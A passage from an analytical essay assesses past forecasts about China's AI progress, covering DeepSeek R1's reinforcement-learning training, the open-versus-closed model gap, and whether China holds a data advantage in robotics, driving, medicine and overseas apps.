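The best test of Sheehan's forecast about reinforcement learning, which he based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by taking a language model already trained on ordinary text and training it on problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it any human-written reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a program scored the model's work using simple rules. It compared the model's answer with the correct one or ran the model's code, and also checked that the work was in the required format.

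The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model answers 398, 408, 418 and 384. Only 408 is right, so it scores 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong attempt is 0.25 below. The method then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.43, to get +1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the right attempt more likely and the steps in the others less likely.

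The model writes its own training examples this way. But when all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore still need problems of the right difficulty, with answers that a program can check.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent during this training.

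Human text was still essential. R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a large part of the web, whereas AlphaGo Zero had started with only the rules of Go. R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To fix this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers began again with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. They then trained on about 800,000 samples that combined the model's best answers with material on other subjects, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety.

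So Sheehan had the direction right. In mathematics and programming, a model can now produce much of the data it needs to improve. This is harder for a marketing plan or a short story, where no program can check whether the answer is right.

He also expected such methods to make chips more valuable, and they do use a lot of compute, since the model writes out many attempts at every problem. In a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he named limited compute and funding as major constraints on Chinese AI. The compute shortage affects customers too. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

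### The current gap and Lee's forecast

China had not caught up with American AI technology by 2023, when Lee's five-year forecast ended. Ding found that Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lee founded his own language-model company, 01.AI, in March 2023, partly because he feared Chinese businesses would fall far behind without one. In the last days of the Biden administration, The Wire China published a profile that treated his forecast as a failure and quoted a professor who said the United States was "dominating today". That verdict is now out of date, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office.

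The best recent estimate of the gap is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. For a given open-weight model, he finds the first publicly sold closed model that scored at least as well on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 130 days when DeepSeek released R1.

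Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Chinese models may be somewhat further behind than public tests suggest. Raschka also notes that labs may have stronger models they haven't released.

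China has still come much closer than most people expected in early 2025, and Lee deserves some credit, because Chinese engineers did quickly apply a known method. But he expected user data to be the reason they succeeded. If it were, the companies with the most users should have been clearly ahead. Alibaba has built strong models, but DeepSeek grew out of a trading firm, and Xu describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as struggling to find good data. Lee's other premise, that the age of discovery was over, has held up even less well, because large language models and the new uses of reinforcement learning both came after his book.

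His loop between users and data could still return in a new form. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A company would then need people who use its model for real work and show it where the model fails. Chinese developers are badly placed to collect this data abroad, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers without the developer seeing how they use it.

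## Where does China have a data advantage in 2026?

The claim that China has a data advantage returned in 2026, but it no longer depends on the number of phone users. The fullest version is in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief that staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published in August. They argue that AI developers have largely used up the public web, so text that anyone can download gives nobody much of an advantage. The scarce data is now held by firms and institutions, and includes business records, paid databases, and readings from machines and sensors that never reach the internet. The staff think China is organising itself to collect this data.

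This argument improves on Lee's because it starts from what AI developers lack rather than from what China has in abundance. In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written testimony for a Commission hearing in April, Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory also concedes more than Lee does, allowing that American organisations may hold more or better data in total. She thinks China's advantage is that the state can push companies, universities and agencies to pool their data, while American firms guard theirs as property. So the claim now depends on whether Chinese data actually gets to where it is useful.

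Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on the national-security implications of trade with China, so its job is to look for risks. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), the transcript of the Commission's hearing, shows that some of the worry goes beyond the evidence. Commissioner Chris Slevin asked what showed that China could turn the data it collects into useful intelligence. Gregory Falco, an engineer at Cornell, replied that Americans could do it and that Chinese universities had published the relevant techniques, but he admitted he had no "smoking gun". Despite the hearing's subtitle, "China's Expanding Strategy for Data Dominance", much of the best evidence against the claim that China has a data advantage comes from the staff's brief.

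### Building a market for data

In April 2020 China's leaders named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. A 2022 policy document, the Data Twenty Articles, created separate rights to hold data, use it and sell products made from it, without settling who owns the data. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023 under the state's economic planning agency, promotes the use of data, while the internet regulator remains in charge of data security.

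Much of the trading is supposed to happen on data exchanges, state-supervised marketplaces where sellers list datasets. According to the Commission's staff, the share of data deals made through the exchanges or registered with them rose from under 5 per cent in 2021 to about 20 per cent in 2024.

That 20 per cent is hard to reconcile with the staff's other figures. They put the whole market at more than 200 billion yuan a year (about $30 billion), so 20 per cent would be more than 40 billion. But the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together traded only about 10 billion yuan in 2023, or 5 per cent of that market. Smaller exchanges, a year's growth and private deals that firms only registered could explain the gap. The staff warn that the trading figures conflict and that sources often don't make clear whether a total is annual or cumulative.

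Government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. The big private technology companies are reluctant to sell theirs, partly because they see it as a competitive advantage and partly because they remember Beijing's crackdown on them after 2020. Most data is still traded through private agreements. This needn't hurt AI, since a factory can sell its records directly to a robot maker, but it counts against the idea that the state can direct data wherever it wants.

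Nigel Cory (2026), a consultant who also testified in April, blames the state's controls. He argues that Beijing is trying to build a data market with laws whose main purpose is control. In December 2024 a district of Chongqing suspended its first auctions of public data. Lawyers who studied the failure found no clear rules on ownership, privacy or the transfer of public data.

To encourage firms to take part, China has allowed them to record data as an asset since January 2024. If a firm spends 10 million yuan compiling records of machine faults, American and international accounting rules treat the whole sum as a cost that year. Chinese rules let the firm record a 10 million yuan asset instead, which makes it look richer and, for that year, more profitable. The asset's initial value is what the data cost to produce, so a useless dataset can be recorded at the same value as a useful one.

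By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data as assets, an average of about 28 million each. Michael Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, told the hearing that China was doing this basically to get out of its debt crisis, although he wants America to let firms record data as an asset too. The staff's figures partly support his explanation, since local governments owned more than 300 of the 417 unlisted companies that had recorded data assets. In June 2026 Beijing stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because local governments' financing companies were using them to get round limits on borrowing. The growth in data assets may therefore be better evidence about local debt than about AI.

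### How good are the "high-quality" datasets?

Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, reported that the country had built more than 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of high-quality datasets by September 2025. That is more than 8,000 times the size of Llama 3's training data, whose 15 trillion tokens would fill about 60,000 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

This mainly shows that petabytes are a poor measure. Video and sensor readings take up far more space than text, and footage of an empty car park adds to the total just as footage of surgery does.

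"High-quality" also has an official meaning. Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026) describes technical standards under which a good dataset has large scale, robust security, a "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. It must not contain anything that violates "socialist core values". The standards also test accuracy and completeness, so they are not just political. The viewpoint requirement hardly matters for a record of gearbox vibrations, but it could remove material a model needs from datasets of court cases or local news.

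In June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan for more such datasets, covering 19 sectors and five newer fields. Jiang (2026) reports in *The world faces an AI data crunch* that the plan calls for a wide range of tested datasets by 2028. The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), set a target of only "a number of" datasets, applications and companies by the end of 2028, which almost any result would meet.

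The practical measures in the draft are more convincing. They include a common evaluation, so that a dataset approved in one place is accepted everywhere, and certified experts to label specialised material. These experts could help fill the gap in expert-made data that Xu found. The draft also warns local governments against rushing to copy one another, which suggests that officials expect some of them to do so.

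Sheehan predicted in 2019 that government incentives would improve the quality of Chinese data. The government has made the effort, but it is less clear whether quality has improved. According to the Commission's staff, 85 per cent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, though that figure predates most of the current campaign. They also note that China has more public datasets than any other country, with 478,205 from local and provincial governments against 363,521 on the American government's data.gov. However, the Chinese total comes from 257 platforms and the American one from a single website, and neither total measures how useful the datasets are.

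The state has also made some data worse. In the years after 2020 it cancelled official economic statistics and banned private estimates that made the economy look bad. This problem is similar to Sheehan's worry about programs learning from false smog figures. Engineers can't recover figures that officials never publish the way they can tidy a badly formatted table.

### What robots need to learn

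The new claim is most plausible for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world. To teach a robot to fold a shirt, developers train a model to turn images and instructions into movements. They need records that combine camera footage, joint movements, the instruction given and whether the attempt worked. Text can't supply these records, and although the web has many videos of people folding shirts, they don't record how hard the person gripped the cloth.

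People therefore have to produce the data. At a government centre in Hubei, Cory writes, people steer nearly 100 humanoid robots as they fold clothes, iron and wipe tables, hundreds of times a day. By December 2025 China had announced more than 40 state-funded centres for collecting robot data, and about two dozen were operating. (At the hearing Cory said China "has built" more than 40, which goes further than his written evidence.) The robot maker AgiBot makes about 50,000 data captures a day at its own site.

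China's industry ministry issued a common format for this data in November 2024 so that companies could combine their recordings. AgiBot and another robot maker, Fourier, have also released open datasets. Cory, citing RAND, attributes these releases to state pressure. Cory thinks the United States has nothing equivalent and should build a shared collection for its own manufacturers. But American developers can presumably use the open Chinese datasets too, so releasing them reduces China's advantage.

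Factories could supply much more data. Staheli describes Chinese firms putting cheap open-weight models into factories and warehouses. Each time a robot picks up or drops a part, or an inspection program catches or misses a defect, the result could become a labelled example. Cory says China already leads the world in robot deployment, so it could collect many such examples. *Two Loops*, the Commission's March 2026 paper, makes the same argument and suggests that such data "may compound into advantages" that American companies can't easily copy.

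This is Lee's loop with robots in place of phones. Factory data improves a model only if the factory passes it to the developer, which users of open-weight models don't have to do. Andrew Lohn of CSET told the Commission that some major American companies use Chinese open models to avoid sending their data to an AI company. A Chinese carmaker might well want to keep its data too. Beijing can press it to share, but the loop will probably work best inside a company that both makes and uses robots.

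Factory data may also be less varied than its volume suggests. A welding arm that makes the same movement 10,000 times a day produces 10,000 nearly identical records. These may help predict when the arm will wear out, but a robot can't learn to clear a table from them. That is probably one reason the state pays people to make robots iron shirts even though China already has so many factories.

None of these witnesses or papers cites a test in which Chinese robots worked better because their developers had more data. Kuiken told the hearing that critics had accused the Commission of falling for Chinese propaganda in *Two Loops*, and he asked the witnesses for their view. Cory said the Commission was "exactly on point", while Lohn thought the benefit came more from the infrastructure China could sell alongside the models than from the models. Researchers could test whether the data helps by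 training the same robot model with and without the pooled Chinese data and comparing the results on new tasks. For now, China seems to be ahead in organising the collection of robot data, which is an advantage if data turns out to be the bottleneck that Cory says it is.

Simulation could shrink that advantage. The draft dataset plan encourages developers to use simulated data where real recordings are scarce or expensive. If simulated data works well enough, computing power will matter more and the collection centres will matter less. Ding made a similar argument about driverless cars in 2019.

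### Whose cars see which roads?

Developers train driverless cars on recordings from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and on what human drivers did in the same situations. Most driving is uneventful, so the valuable recordings are of rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van.

Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, told the Commission that it matters whose cars drive around Europe, because the companies that collect the driving data can build better self-driving systems. He thought Chinese firms would gain an advantage in the quantity of data if their cars collected it. But he gave no figures for how much driving data either country's firms have. Mileage alone would be a poor measure of that, because one company might keep every recording and another only the unusual ones.

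China also restricts where certain American-made cars can drive, and the United States limits Chinese software and connectivity equipment in cars sold there. Each country's companies will therefore probably have the best data on their own country's roads and compete for data mostly outside both countries.

### Faces and patients

Staheli also says China has a "structural data advantage" in facial recognition, but she cites no study to support this. The best evidence is still the study of police contracts by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, who showed that police data helped Chinese firms develop commercial software. But they compared these firms only with one another, so their result doesn't show that the data put them ahead of American rivals. They also counted new software products, which doesn't measure how accurate the products are.

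The finding may not apply to factories either, because a knife factory's records are of little use to a tyre maker, whereas police face data has an obvious commercial use.

Medicine may be a better candidate. Kania singled it out in 2019, and at the 2026 hearing Edward You, a former FBI agent who specialises in biotechnology, said that China was sponsoring more clinical trials of CAR-T therapy than any other country. CAR-T therapy modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. He argued that trial results were probably far more valuable than the genetic data that American rules concentrate on. Trial results show what happened to patients after a treatment, which is what developers of the next treatment want to know. He also said that some of the data came from American patients in trials held in the United States. This advantage is narrow, but it is easier to see how trial results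 would lead to a better product than how most of the 500 petabytes would.

### TikTok and data from abroad

Sheehan expected Chinese companies to gain more data, and more diverse data, if TikTok and other Chinese apps kept growing abroad. They did, and TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021. But a 2024 American law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of TikTok in the United States. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent took charge of American users' data. ByteDance still has users in many other countries, so Sheehan's forecast has largely come true outside the United States.

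Shopping apps have spread too. Cory estimates that Chinese platforms handle about half of online sales by value across the main Southeast Asian economies, and he expects the loop Lee described to strengthen their position. He also told the hearing that nobody outside fully understands how the Chinese state's legal access to such data works in practice.

Cory was one of the most worried witnesses, but he didn't think China was ahead overall. He told the Commission that China had always had plenty of data, but that quality mattered more for training AI. He said Chinese firms needed foreign data for its diversity more than American firms did, because American firms were "naturally global". He wanted Washington to help American firms keep what he called, "for lack of a better phrase", America's data lead.
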